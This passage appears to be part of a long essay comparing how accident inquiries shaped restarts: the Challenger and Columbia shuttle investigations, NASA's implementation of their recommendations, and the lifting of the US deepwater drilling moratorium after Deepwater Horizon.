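The commission gave Reagan its report in June after interviewing more than 160 people. It found that a booster joint failed because of a faulty design and caused the accident, and that the decision to launch was a contributing cause. NASA needed to fix both problems, since the old joint was unsafe in the cold and managers could have ignored another warning even after it was replaced.

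NASA and Thiokol had known about problems with the joint for years, and an improved design had been suggested as early as 1981. From December 1982 NASA classed the seals as "Criticality 1", the category for parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded the second of the joint's two seals on one flight, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem is resolved or waived.

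Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, waived that constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who approved launches, knew about the constraint or the waivers, although Mulloy testified that everyone had known. The commission found no mention of the seal problem in the several inches of paperwork that certified Challenger as ready. Yet six months before the accident NASA had ordered 72 steel booster casings that would fit an improved joint.

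The commission criticized the safety staff for missing problems they should have noticed, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program". It also found that other checks had weakened. About 770 of the contractor's technicians could approve their own and their colleagues' work in some areas, because NASA no longer had enough inspectors. During preparations for Challenger's last flight, managers had waived 60 of 146 required structural inspections. Technicians who accidentally damaged an orbiter did not always report it, because they feared for their jobs.

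### The House committee's different diagnosis

Congress had agreed to wait for the commission before deciding what else to do. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the commission's work and held ten hearings of its own. Its October report, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agreed with most of the commission's work but disagreed about the underlying problem.

The commission had written that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts, which implied that NASA needed to pass information upwards more reliably. The committee replied that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and that headquarters had received at least one detailed briefing. It thought the fundamental problem was poor technical decision-making over several years by top NASA and contractor personnel,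 who had evidence that the seals were getting worse but did not understand or fully accept how serious the problem was. They chose a 27-month repair program during which the shuttle kept flying, and nobody proposed grounding it.

The commission's account explains the evening before the launch, when Reinartz kept a warning from the people who could have acted on it. The committee's account better explains 1985, when senior managers had been briefed and flew anyway. The two accounts call for different remedies. An agency can fix a broken reporting line by redrawing its organisation chart, but a new chart does not help managers who receive a warning and misjudge it. The committee thought that NASA circulated too much information for anyone to pick out what was important.

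The committee also concluded that NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches. It put part of the blame on the administration and on Congress, including itself, for expecting a reliable schedule at low cost. The commission had described the "relentless pressure" to fly more often, but it had avoided budgets and anything that might interfere with Congress, which it interpreted as outside its charge.

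### Feynman's appendix

Feynman thought the trouble lay in how NASA reasoned about risk. He asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle, and reported their answers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

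Feynman traced part of the gap to how managers had interpreted the damaged seals. On one flight hot gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring, and NASA called this a safety factor of three because the ring could have lost three times as much before it failed. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the ring to burn at all. If an ordinary load cracks a bridge beam a third of the way through, the crack shows that the engineers misunderstood something, not that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be. Nobody can say whether the next crack will stop in the same place. Managers had nevertheless grown more confident with each successful flight.

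None of the commission's nine recommendations asked NASA to estimate the odds of losing a shuttle. According to Logsdon, the commission toned down the harsher criticism of NASA that Feynman wanted, and the volume containing his appendix came out well after the main report. In 1987 and 1988, a committee of the National Research Council (NRC), through which the US national academies advise the government, reviewed NASA's handling of risk and made a complaint similar to Feynman's. It found that NASA relied on the judgment of experienced people with little quantitative analysis, and called the process "subjective".

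### Nine steps towards the next launch

The Rogers Commission adopted its recommendations unanimously. Its *Report to the President* (1986) introduces them as a way "to help assure the return to safe flight", and the preface describes that return as the commission's objective. A closing note urges the administration and the nation to keep supporting NASA. The commission did not ask whether the country should continue sending crews up in shuttles.

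The table gives the recommendations in plain words. The right-hand column shows what had come of each by the time the shuttle flew again, drawing on Logsdon's history and NASA's 1987 progress report, *Implementation of the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission*.

| | The commission asked NASA to | Position at or near the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace or redesign the booster joint, with an NRC committee watching | New joint, after five full-length test firings |
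| 2 | Give one program manager control of the shuttle's money and work, promote astronauts to management and set up a flight safety panel | New director at headquarters with control of the budget; ten current or former astronauts in key posts; panel in place, with a different reporting line |
| 3 | Review every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle or ruin a mission, with an NRC audit | Parts on the most critical list up from 617 to 1,568 |
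| 4 | Create a safety office that answers to the head of NASA | Office in place from July 1986 |
| 5 | End the isolation of Marshall's managers, control launch constraints and record launch reviews | New managers at Marshall; new rules on constraints and minutes |
| 6 | Improve tyres, brakes and steering, and avoid planned landings in Florida until they pass tests | Better brakes; first landings in the California desert; carbon brakes still to come |
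| 7 | Provide an escape system for gliding flight and more options if engines fail early | A pole for sliding clear of the wing, for use below 20,000 feet |
| 8 | Match the number of flights to its resources, and end the country's reliance on the shuttle alone | Most commercial satellites moved to other rockets |
| 9 | Tighten maintenance and stop waiving inspections | No waivers on hardware for the first flight |

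Nearly all of these are bounded recommendations, but the commission did not separate the repairs NASA had to finish before the next launch from those that could follow it. It insisted on a new joint, asked NASA to find out which other critical parts needed improvement "prior to flight", and left the remaining decisions to NASA.

Much of the work had begun before the commission's report came out. Rear Admiral Richard Truly, a former astronaut, took charge of the shuttle program in February 1986, and on 24 March he issued a plan that already included a new joint, a review of critical parts and a reassessment of the management structure. Truly later said that NASA had followed the plan almost exactly. The commission therefore should not be credited with every repair on its list. The clearest evidence of its influence is what happened to Truly's timetable.

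### The booster joint, from recommendation to launch

The boosters travelled from Utah in segments, which workers stacked in Florida. The rim of one segment, called the tang, fit into a U-shaped groove, called the clevis, on the segment below. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap between them. When the motor lit, the pressure bent the metal and widened the gap. The O-rings could spring out fast enough to fill it when warm, but not when cold.

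The commission wanted a joint that was at least as strong as the casing around it and would seal regardless of temperature, rough handling, assembly errors or repeated use. It told NASA to test the joint across the full range of conditions and not to rule out any design too early because of schedule, cost or "reliance on existing hardware".

In March 1986, Truly put James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, in charge of the redesign. Kingsbury predicted a new motor within 12 months and told a newspaper that NASA could use everything it had and "just modify it". NASA hoped to use the 72 casings it had ordered in 1985. Reinartz had told Kingsbury and another senior Marshall official about Thiokol's worries the night before Challenger's launch.

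Members of the commission thought that NASA was moving too fast and might repeat its mistakes, and by 7 May newspapers had reported their concern. Two days later Truly replaced Kingsbury with John Thomas, a change already in preparation, and promised an independent group of experts to oversee the work. The commission thus got NASA to agree to an oversight panel a month before formally recommending one. The NRC named the panel's chairman, Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, on the day the commission's report came out.

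NASA still chose a design that used the existing casings. The design added a metal lip to hold the tang in place, a third O-ring, better insulation and an electric heater. In October 1986 the Stever panel gave it lukewarm support, saying that engineers would probably have preferred a more fundamentally different design if NASA had not wanted to reuse the casings. The panel told NASA to keep an alternative design in reserve and to do many more tests. NASA agreed after what Logsdon calls a spirited internal debate, and decided to build a second stand for full-size test firings.

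In one case, the panel made NASA's task easier. The commission had asked for "full consideration" of firing the motor upright, as it stands at launch. That would have required a new $20 million stand and at least another year. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol argued that they could reproduce the stresses of flight better with the motor on its side. The panel accepted that horizontal tests could be appropriate, and NASA dropped the upright test with this outside approval.

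Between 1986 and August 1988 the team test-fired 76 small motors, ran 18 short full-scale tests of the joints, and fired five full-size motors for their full burn time. The new joint passed its first full-scale test in August 1987, but in December a ring in the nozzle failed. Engineers could not tell whether the cause was the design or an unusually harsh test. To save time, NASA went back to a modified version of the older ring, which had worked in the August test, and refitted the boosters already waiting for the next flight.

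The last firing was the riskiest. The Stever panel wanted NASA to damage the seals on purpose, with the worst credible flaw, to find out whether the backups would hold. Most people at NASA opposed this. The test would cost $20 million, and a failure would stop the launch, even though no real booster was likely to have such damage. Truly approved it. The team cut channels past the main seals, using a putty knife and shoelaces among other things, and fired the motor on 18 August 1988. The backups held.

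On 9 September 1988 the panel told NASA that it had "no basis for objection" to the schedule, but that risks remained and NASA would have to judge whether they were acceptable. Discovery lifted off on 29 September with five astronauts aboard, 32 months after the accident.

In the spring of 1986 NASA planned to fly again by July 1987 at the latest. Logsdon thinks that NASA and its contractors might have managed this on their own, but that the date became impossible once NASA accepted outside oversight. So the Stever panel's questions, along with the failed ring, account for a good part of the 14-month delay. The panel could not order anything, and it reported to the head of the agency it was checking. But everyone knew that NASA would find it very hard to launch over the panel's objection, which gave its advice force as long as the shuttle stayed on the ground.

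### The new safety office

In its fourth recommendation, the commission called for a safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA, enough staff to do the job and independence from the programs it checked. This recommendation had no equivalent of the Stever panel. James Fletcher, whom Reagan had brought back to lead NASA in May 1986, took personal responsibility for it. On 8 July, a month after the report, he appointed George Rodney to run the office.

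By the summer of 1987 the office was taking part in the booster redesign and the review of critical parts, and it could take problems to the head of the agency. NASA called it the "final arbiter" of safety. It had what NASA called "functional" authority over the safety groups at the agency's field centres and major contractors, meaning that it set policy and standards for people who worked in someone else's organisation.

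Within the shuttle program, the manager responsible for safety and quality came from the Johnson Space Center's own safety directorate and reported to the deputy director who ran the program from day to day. NASA saw this as an advantage because program managers got continuous advice from safety professionals while the separate line to headquarters stayed open. But the commission had asked for an independent safety office, and under this arrangement some of the staff whose job was to object worked for the people they might have to object to. In 2003 the investigators of the Columbia disaster concluded that NASA had never given its safety organisation the independence the commission wanted.

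NASA could not test its new channels of communication by deliberately introducing a flaw, as it could with hardware. In 1987 it predicted that they "should eliminate the possibility" of serious problems failing to reach senior managers. Shortly before Discovery's launch, a NASA committee reported a positive change in attitudes to safety and a "healthy redundancy" of reviews. These findings were encouraging but came from inside the agency.

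### Thirty days to answer

On 13 June 1986, a week after receiving the commission's recommendations, Reagan wrote to Fletcher that NASA should carry them all out as soon as possible. He gave the agency 30 days to report "how and when" it would do so, with milestones for measuring progress, which left NASA no room to argue about whether to comply. Carter, by contrast, had turned down the Kemeny Commission's first recommendation.

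NASA replied on time with *Actions to Implement the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* (1986), dated 14 July. In it, Fletcher agreed with the commission and set out a team, a task and usually a date for each of the nine recommendations. The schedule put the next launch no earlier than the first months of 1988. Congress and the press could check NASA's progress against these specific commitments, but the commission could not, because it dissolved in early August, before most of the first deadlines.

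The commission had proposed that NASA assess its own progress and report it to the president after a year. The commission named outside reviewers for two of its nine recommendations, those on the joint and the critical parts. For most of the others, NASA decided whether it had complied.

The flight safety panel is a small example. The commission wanted it to report to the shuttle program manager, but NASA made it report to the new safety office and kept an informal link to the program. In 1987 NASA concluded that this met "the intent of the Commission recommendations". The change was probably an improvement, since a panel outside the program is freer to criticise it. But no one outside NASA had the job of approving the change, and the same reasoning could have excused a worse one.

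The flight rate was a more serious problem. The commission had asked for a schedule that matched NASA's resources. In October 1986 NASA published a schedule that rose to 14 or 16 flights a year within four years of the restart. A separate NRC panel, requested by a House subcommittee, estimated that four orbiters could sustain 11 to 13 flights a year with significant improvements, and 8 to 10 without them. The House science committee also reported in October 1986 that pressure for an unrealistic number of flights persisted in parts of NASA.

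That committee also examined NASA, and told it to report by 15 February 1987 on its response to every recommendation in the committee's own report. Unlike the commission, the committee would still exist when NASA replied. But it was not neutral, since it had approved the shuttle's funding for years. Its members admitted that they had tended to take each successful flight as proof that the whole program was sound.

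With nobody else deciding which repairs had to come first, work on the booster determined when flights resumed. NASA improved the main engines and brakes and modified fuel valves that could have closed by accident and destroyed the shuttle, but left most of the larger changes for later flights. Aldrich, who by then directed the whole program from Washington, had warned at the end of 1986 that "the really major changes take years".

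## 2003 to 2006: the Columbia board and the restart conditions that were not fully met

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas, 16 minutes before its planned landing, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had completed 87 missions since resuming launches after the Challenger accident. The Columbia investigators also checked what remained of the reforms made after Challenger. Their report is therefore the most direct evidence available on whether an accident commission's reforms last.

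### A board that NASA appointed

NASA lost contact with Columbia just before 9 a.m. Eastern time. By 10:30 its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had activated an outside board to investigate. He could act that quickly because NASA's contingency plan, written after Challenger, already listed most of the members by job title. They included the safety chiefs of the Air Force and the Navy and the FAA's head of accident investigation. O'Keefe appointed Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chairman.

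The plan also tied the inquiry closely to NASA, the agency under investigation. NASA's head chose the chairman and issued the charter, and the agency supplied the first administrators and the lawyer. Two senior NASA officials sat with the board without a vote. One of them, Bryan O'Connor, ran the safety office, which the board would have to examine. Members of Congress objected within days, and some wanted a presidential commission like the one that had investigated Challenger.

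The board was also dissatisfied with its charter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to its main report, lists the changes the members wanted. These included their own technical staff and records, a budget controlled by the chairman, the power to add members and the right to publish minority views. They also wanted to release their report to Congress, the White House, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time as to NASA. O'Keefe agreed and signed a new charter on 18 February, after three drafts.

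Five more people joined the board between 6 February and 5 March, bringing it to 13 members. They were a former secretary of the Air Force, a Nobel laureate in physics, the retired head of an engineering company, the space historian John Logsdon, and Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission. The only voting member who worked for NASA was the director of one of its research centres. On 25 February Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove the senior managers who had prepared and run Columbia's flight from the team supporting the inquiry. O'Keefe reassigned several of them, and O'Connor and the other non-voting official returned to their usual jobs.

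The board still depended on NASA for much of the work. About 400 NASA engineers supported its staff of about 120. A small team under a Navy nuclear engineer decided which results needed an independent check and ran some tests itself, to guard against errors or bias in the NASA engineers' analysis. The board also moved its documents from a NASA database to a server managed by the Justice Department.

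Congress wanted a broader inquiry than the contingency plan called for. At the request of the committees that oversee NASA, the board reviewed the whole shuttle program from its beginning, including the budgets that Congress itself had approved. It opened its offices and files to congressional staff, except for confidential witness statements, which Congress could see only under a special agreement.

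The board promised witnesses confidentiality and did not put them under oath, because people who fear losing their jobs tend not to describe their own mistakes. In return, it gave up assigning personal blame and left that to NASA and Congress.

The board's independence depended on O'Keefe's consent. If he had refused to change the charter, the board could have done little except complain to Congress. But he needed findings that people would believe, and the early complaints showed that they would not believe a board under NASA's control.

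### The foam and the habit of accepting it

Workers covered the shuttle's external tank with insulating foam because the fuel inside was cold enough to form ice on bare metal. They sprayed the foam by hand around awkward fittings such as the bipod, a pair of struts that held the front of the orbiter to the tank. The foam formed a ramp over each strut.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a large piece of foam broke off the left ramp and struck the front edge of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam made a hole in a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the material that protected the hottest parts of the orbiter. The crew noticed nothing, and ground staff found the strike on film the next day. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2,800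 °C) entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

NASA required the tank to shed no debris. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), the panel that later checked NASA's repairs. The left bipod ramp had lost foam on nearly 10% of the 72 missions where cameras could see it. The last case before the accident was in October 2002, two flights earlier, when a large piece damaged one of the boosters. NASA began redesigning the ramp but kept flying.

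The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied the same habit in the history of Challenger's O-rings and called it the normalization of deviance. After each safe flight, engineers accept a known fault a little more readily. Vaughan testified to the board in April 2003, and it adopted the idea.

During Columbia's flight, engineers tried to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. They asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, but mission managers did not obtain them. The engineers' main tool was a computer model called Crater, which Boeing staff used on an impact 400 times outside its validated range. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings, but the board concluded that they "simply listened and concurred".

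The board gave the organisational causes the same weight as the foam. These causes included a budget that had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and barriers that kept engineers' doubts from reaching the people who made decisions.

The board had stronger evidence for the physical cause of the accident than for the cultural one. Five separate lines of analysis, from sensor readings to the pattern of the wreckage, pointed to the same part of the wing, and the board test-fired foam to check the result. Nobody can run a comparable test on a culture. The managers could also say that foam had come off dozens of times and every crew had landed. That is their best defence, but it does not excuse their choice not to request pictures of the wing, which other government agencies might have been able to provide.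 That choice was a mistake whether or not the wing was damaged.

### What was left of the 1986 reforms

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent" one that the Rogers Commission described. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that the program did not work that way.

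The board found that the safety office NASA had set up in answer to the Rogers Commission "did not meet the Commission's intent". Its head had no direct authority over the safety staff at the field centres, who were still funded mostly by the activities they were supposed to check. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, pointed this out in 1990 and proposed a central budget, but NASA had still not created one in 2003.

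NASA did carry out another reform, but later reversed it. After Challenger it had moved control of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, so that rival field centres could not keep problems to themselves. In February 1996 the administrator, Daniel Goldin, gave control back to Houston. O'Connor, who then ran the program at headquarters, argued that NASA was returning to the flawed structure it had before Challenger, and resigned when Goldin went ahead. He came back in 2002 as head of safety, and in that role sat with the board the following February. The number of civil servants working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003.

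Much of this happened because of money. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early flights, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended much less government oversight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire, replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice and handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996. It gave up tens of thousands of government inspection points, although the Rogers Commission had criticized it for having too few inspectors.

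In 1999 a review team that NASA had appointed after several close calls also warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. The program made no such change before the Columbia accident.

Other results of 1986 did last. The redesigned booster joint held on every later flight. The shuttle never went back to launching private satellites, because Reagan had ended that business as national policy. Even one organisational reform, the contingency plan, still worked 17 years later, when it produced the Columbia board within two hours. NASA had no financial reason to weaken any of these, but it saved money each time it cut inspectors or headquarters staff, and the effect on safety did not show for years.

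The board blamed the White House and Congress as well as NASA, because they had set the budgets and expected the flights. Its case that a properly independent safety office would have saved Columbia is weaker. In 1986 nobody thought to invite safety staff to the conference call the night before Challenger's launch, but in 2003 they attended the meetings and agreed with everyone else. A separate budget might have made them bolder, but they also needed engineers who could see that the Crater model's results could not be trusted.

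### Fifteen conditions for the next flight

The Rogers Commission had mostly let NASA decide which repairs had to come before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) made that decision itself, marking 15 of its 29 recommendations "RTF", for return to flight. These were restart conditions, although the board had no power to enforce them.

| Subject | Before the next flight | Later |
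|---|---|---|
| Foam and heat shield | Stop the tank shedding foam; toughen the heat shield; inspect the wing panels; be able to inspect and repair the shield in orbit | Study how panels age in use; keep enough spares; build better computer models of damage |
| Cameras and sensors | Three useful views of each launch; pictures of the tank and wings in flight; routine images from the government's mapping agency | Modern sensors and recorders on the orbiter |
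| Workmanship | Test the devices that catch the boosters' bolts; have two people present when workers seal a compartment; use the standard definition of stray debris; photograph hidden parts digitally | Inspect all wiring; correct and digitise the engineering drawings |
| Management | A flight schedule that matches resources; emergency training for mission managers; a detailed plan for reorganisation | An independent technical authority; a safety office with its own money and direct control; a stronger office for coordinating the program's parts |
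| Long-term use | None | Recertify the whole vehicle before flying it beyond 2010 |

The board required some of the technical work before shuttle flights resumed, but it let all three large reorganisations wait until afterwards. It had expected a fairly quick return to flight and did not want to delay it until NASA had rebuilt its management. So NASA had to produce a written plan for the reorganisation before flying again, then report its progress to Congress each year.

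The most important of the postponed reforms was the technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group could waive a requirement, and it would verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Challenger's booster manager could not have waived his own launch constraint. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by Graham Warwick on the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

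The board knew that the postponed recommendations were the ones most likely to fail, and it wrote that people inside NASA would resist them. It had no confidence that the extra vigilance that follows an accident could keep the shuttle flying safely for more than a few years. But it classed the postponed recommendations as "continuing to fly" and set a deadline only for recertification. Once the shuttle was flying again, NASA could keep postponing them without missing a launch.

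### The task group and its method

O'Keefe also appointed the people who would check NASA's work. In June 2003, before the board had published its report, he chose two veteran astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to lead the Return to Flight Task Group. Covey had piloted the 1988 flight that ended the Challenger grounding. The group grew to 25 members and monitored NASA's implementation of the 15 restart conditions only.

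The Return to Flight Task Group judged whether NASA had met the intent of the board's recommendations, and did not propose remedies. One member compared the job to a baseball umpire's, calling balls and strikes in a zone that the board had drawn, according to the group's interim report (2004). For each condition, the group first wrote down its own interpretation. NASA then submitted a "closure package" of evidence, members visited factories and reviews, and the group voted on whether NASA had met the recommendation's intent.

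For example, NASA sent every wing panel back to the manufacturer for tests and submitted its package in April 2004. Nine days later, at a public meeting, the group provisionally closed the inspection item but attached four conditions, including an updated maintenance manual and the release of test data. It gave final approval in February 2005, after the last documents arrived.

The Return to Flight Task Group approved the easier conditions first, with six in December 2004, the one on wing panels in February 2005 and five more on 8 June. It took up the three hardest on 27 June, 16 days before the planned launch, and found that NASA had met none of them. Its *Executive Summary* (2005) explains why.

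NASA had removed the foam ramp that destroyed Columbia, improved how foam was sprayed elsewhere and added heaters to prevent ice. But the tank could still shed pieces large enough to cripple the orbiter, partly because its engineers had met the program's debris limits before tests showed that the heat shield was weaker than those limits assumed.

NASA also fell short on the heat shield. It considered 17 ways to strengthen the orbiter and chose four to complete before the flight. It dropped its longer plan after President George W. Bush decided in 2004 to retire the shuttle by 2010.

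The group split almost evenly on repairs in orbit. Everyone agreed on what the repair kits could do, but a slim majority held that a repair was usable only if NASA could rely on it in an emergency.

The board had told NASA to "initiate an aggressive program" to eliminate debris, and the task group and its technical panel disagreed about whether NASA had done so. The task group read the recommendation as requiring NASA to eliminate all debris that could do critical damage. The panel argued that NASA had complied because it had plainly started an aggressive program. The panel's reading was closer to the literal text, but under it NASA could have met the condition without making the tank any safer.

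The Return to Flight Task Group marked the reorganisation condition as met because NASA had a mature plan, but it reported mixed progress on the changes themselves. Some people at NASA still opposed the technical authority. The group wrote that NASA "simply disagrees" with the board about the safety office, a position it sympathised with, and that NASA did not intend to put the field centres' safety staff directly under headquarters. NASA had failed to carry out much the same reform after 1986.

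### The case for launching with three items open

The task group did not think the three failures should stop the launch. It pointed out that some of the board's recommendations "bordered on the impossible", partly because the heat shield had not been designed for repair in space. It thought NASA had made the shuttle safer and understood its limits better, but insisted that only NASA could judge whether the remaining risk was low enough. This kept NASA responsible for its own decisions, but it also meant that no outside body gave an opinion on whether the shuttle was safe enough to fly, the question most people cared about.

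NASA's argument relied on several partial protections. The tank would shed less foam, and new cameras and a sensor boom would show most damage early in the flight. If the crew could not repair the damage, they could shelter on the space station until another shuttle fetched them. NASA planned that refuge for the first two flights only, and the task group expected that using it would end the shuttle program.

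Covey gave the most practical reason for launching. After the flight, he told Kestenbaum (2005), in the radio report *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, that NASA could have learned many of the flight's lessons only by flying. Wind tunnels and test panels could not fully reproduce how the foam behaved during a launch. But the Rogers Commission and the Columbia board had both criticized NASA for treating an operating vehicle as if its testing were over. To be consistent, NASA needed to run the flight as a test. It called the first two missions test flights, though the task group observed that NASA had planned them as much to supply the space station as to test the shuttle.

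### Seven members object

Seven members of the group, including Dan Crippen, Susan Helms and Rosemary O'Leary, wrote a joint criticism, which appeared as an annex to the group's final report on 17 August 2005. They finished it before the launch, but the public could not read it until eight days after the crew landed, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005).

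In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Daniel Crippen and colleagues (2005) accepted that the improvements were real and often significant. But they argued that assessing the conditions one at a time made the overall effort look more successful than it was. They thought NASA had spent two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion without being able to say clearly what it had achieved.

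They blamed the schedule above all. Ten days after the accident, NASA planned the next launch for 3 April 2003, less than two months away. It then kept postponing the launch, usually to a date only a few months off. Engineers chose whatever they could finish in time, and several told the group that they would have worked differently if they had known the shuttle would stay grounded for two years. As a result, NASA selected a material for repairing heat tiles in orbit because it was almost ready, not because anyone thought it was the best. It also relied on a simple lip to divert water from a fuel pipe. The lip proved inadequate, and NASA had to bring Discovery back from the launch pad to install a heater.

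The members also described how the conditions became softer over time. When a repair proved too hard, managers stopped calling it mandatory and promised their "best effort" instead. At a formal review in February 2005, a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody objected. Some closure packages arrived early, apparently so that NASA could learn what the group would accept. The members thought this taught staff that nothing was really mandatory.

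Their most interesting criticism was that NASA had accepted every recommendation at once, before its engineers had compared them with the other dangers the agency was already tracking. The board admitted that it had not made this comparison either. NASA might have improved safety more by spending some of the money on hazards unrelated to foam, but a public list of 15 conditions made it hard to spend on anything else. Any bounded set of recommendations concentrates effort on the last accident in this way, though its narrow focus also lets outsiders check whether the agency has complied.

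The seven were a minority of the group and wrote with hindsight, as they acknowledged. It is also unclear how NASA could have known at the start that the work would take until 2005. But the seven did not need hindsight to notice that staff were building hardware before anyone had written down what it had to do.

### Foam again

Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later a new camera on the tank showed a piece of foam, weighing roughly a pound, breaking away. It missed the orbiter. NASA suspended further launches the next day, while the crew was still in space.

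The foam came from a long ridge that protected cables and pipes on the outside of the tank from the rush of air. According to the Return to Flight Task Group, engineers knew before the flight that the ridge could produce large debris, and foam had come off such ridges on two early missions. Because they had seen no losses since then, NASA accepted most of the existing design and replaced only the front 10 feet of the 38-foot ridge on the hydrogen tank. The board had condemned this kind of reliance on a good flight record.

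The board's recommendations on cameras and inspection worked better. The new pictures showed the foam loss within hours, and inspection of the orbiter in space found strips of filler sticking out between the heat tiles. An astronaut pulled them out by hand on a spacewalk. On Columbia's last flight, managers never obtained pictures of the damaged wing.

The second grounding lasted a little over 11 months. NASA removed the long ridges, but at the final review in June 2006, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declined to approve the launch because smaller foam ramps over the tank's brackets could still break off. Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe as administrator, overruled them. He argued that waiting would crowd the remaining flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the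 station. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in 2011, and lost no more crews. That record is only weak evidence that the repairs made it safer. If the risk had still been 1 in 100 per flight, the figure working engineers gave Feynman in 1986, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 80%.

### What became of the technical authority

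Before the 2005 launch, NASA set up its technical authority in the chief engineer's office. The task group thought the design matched what the board had wanted. The shuttle's managers, who had to consider cost and schedule, no longer directly controlled technical requirements.

The June 2006 review was the new system's first hard test, because the chief engineer was the official who held the authority. The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' objection did not reach the people who made the final decision. In 2006 Scolese and O'Connor, the officials responsible for engineering and safety, objected in writing, and Griffin, the head of NASA, had to answer them. That was an improvement in how warnings reached decision-makers. But the board had also written that an independent safety function should be able to "shut down the flight preparation processes". Scolese and O'Connor could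 not do that, and could only make Griffin take responsibility for going ahead.

Griffin then changed the arrangement so that, under rules NASA issued in 2007, technical authority passed from the administrator through the chief engineer to the directors of the field centres. The engineers who exercised it worked at those centres, but they remained outside the program's chain of command and were not paid from its budget. The board had wanted headquarters to fund the authority directly, partly because it had seen how little independence safety staff at the centres had kept. NASA kept Griffin's version after the shuttle retired and applied it to later programs.

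## 2010 to 2012: Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, where restarts did not wait for the report

A restart does not always depend on a commission's report. After both shuttle accidents, NASA flew again only once the panel had reported. But in 2010 the US government lifted a ban on deepwater drilling three months before its oil spill commission reported, and in 2012 a Japanese reactor began supplying electricity on the day that a parliamentary commission published its findings on the Fukushima meltdowns.

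### A ban that ended early

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well. Eleven people died. More than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers contained the well in July.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling in May. A federal court threw out the ban, and he issued a new one in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). The judge had objected that the government gave no good reason to treat every rig as dangerous because one had failed.

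Salazar lifted the second ban on 12 October, about seven weeks ahead of schedule, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). He relied on a report by Michael Bromwich, head of the agency that regulated drilling, who had held eight public forums on safety and spill response. To restart drilling, an operator needed its chief executive to certify that the company complied with all the rules, including a new one on drilling safety, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume* (2010). The operator also had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well. Bromwich's agency planned to inspect every deepwater operation before it restarted.

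President Barack Obama had created a commission in May to find the causes of the disaster, and it was still at work. In NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), Peter Lehner, who ran the environmental group, called the decision to lift the moratorium premature because nobody yet knew what had caused the blowout. He had a point, since experts were still examining the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well, when the commission reported in January 2011. But equipment for capping a well is useful whatever made the well fail, so Interior could reasonably require it before anyone knew the cause.

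Drilling did not resume immediately. Industry representatives feared that slow permits would amount to a ban in practice. On 28 February 2011, seven weeks after the commission's report, Interior approved the first permit for the kind of well it had suspended. The delay came from Interior's own October condition that companies first assemble a containment system they could show to the regulator, rather than from waiting for the report. As in the US licensing pause of 1979–80, the government agency in charge set the terms for ending the halt and judged when companies had met them.

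### One careless company or a complacent industry

Obama's *Executive Order 13543* (2010) allowed the commission up to seven members and gave them six months from their first meeting to report. They had to examine the root causes and develop options for preventing and limiting spills, including changes to laws, industry practice and the organisation of federal agencies. Their task did not include advising on when drilling should restart. The Energy Department supplied the money and staff, so the commission did not depend on Interior, the department whose regulation it had to examine. NASA, by contrast, had paid for the Challenger inquiry.

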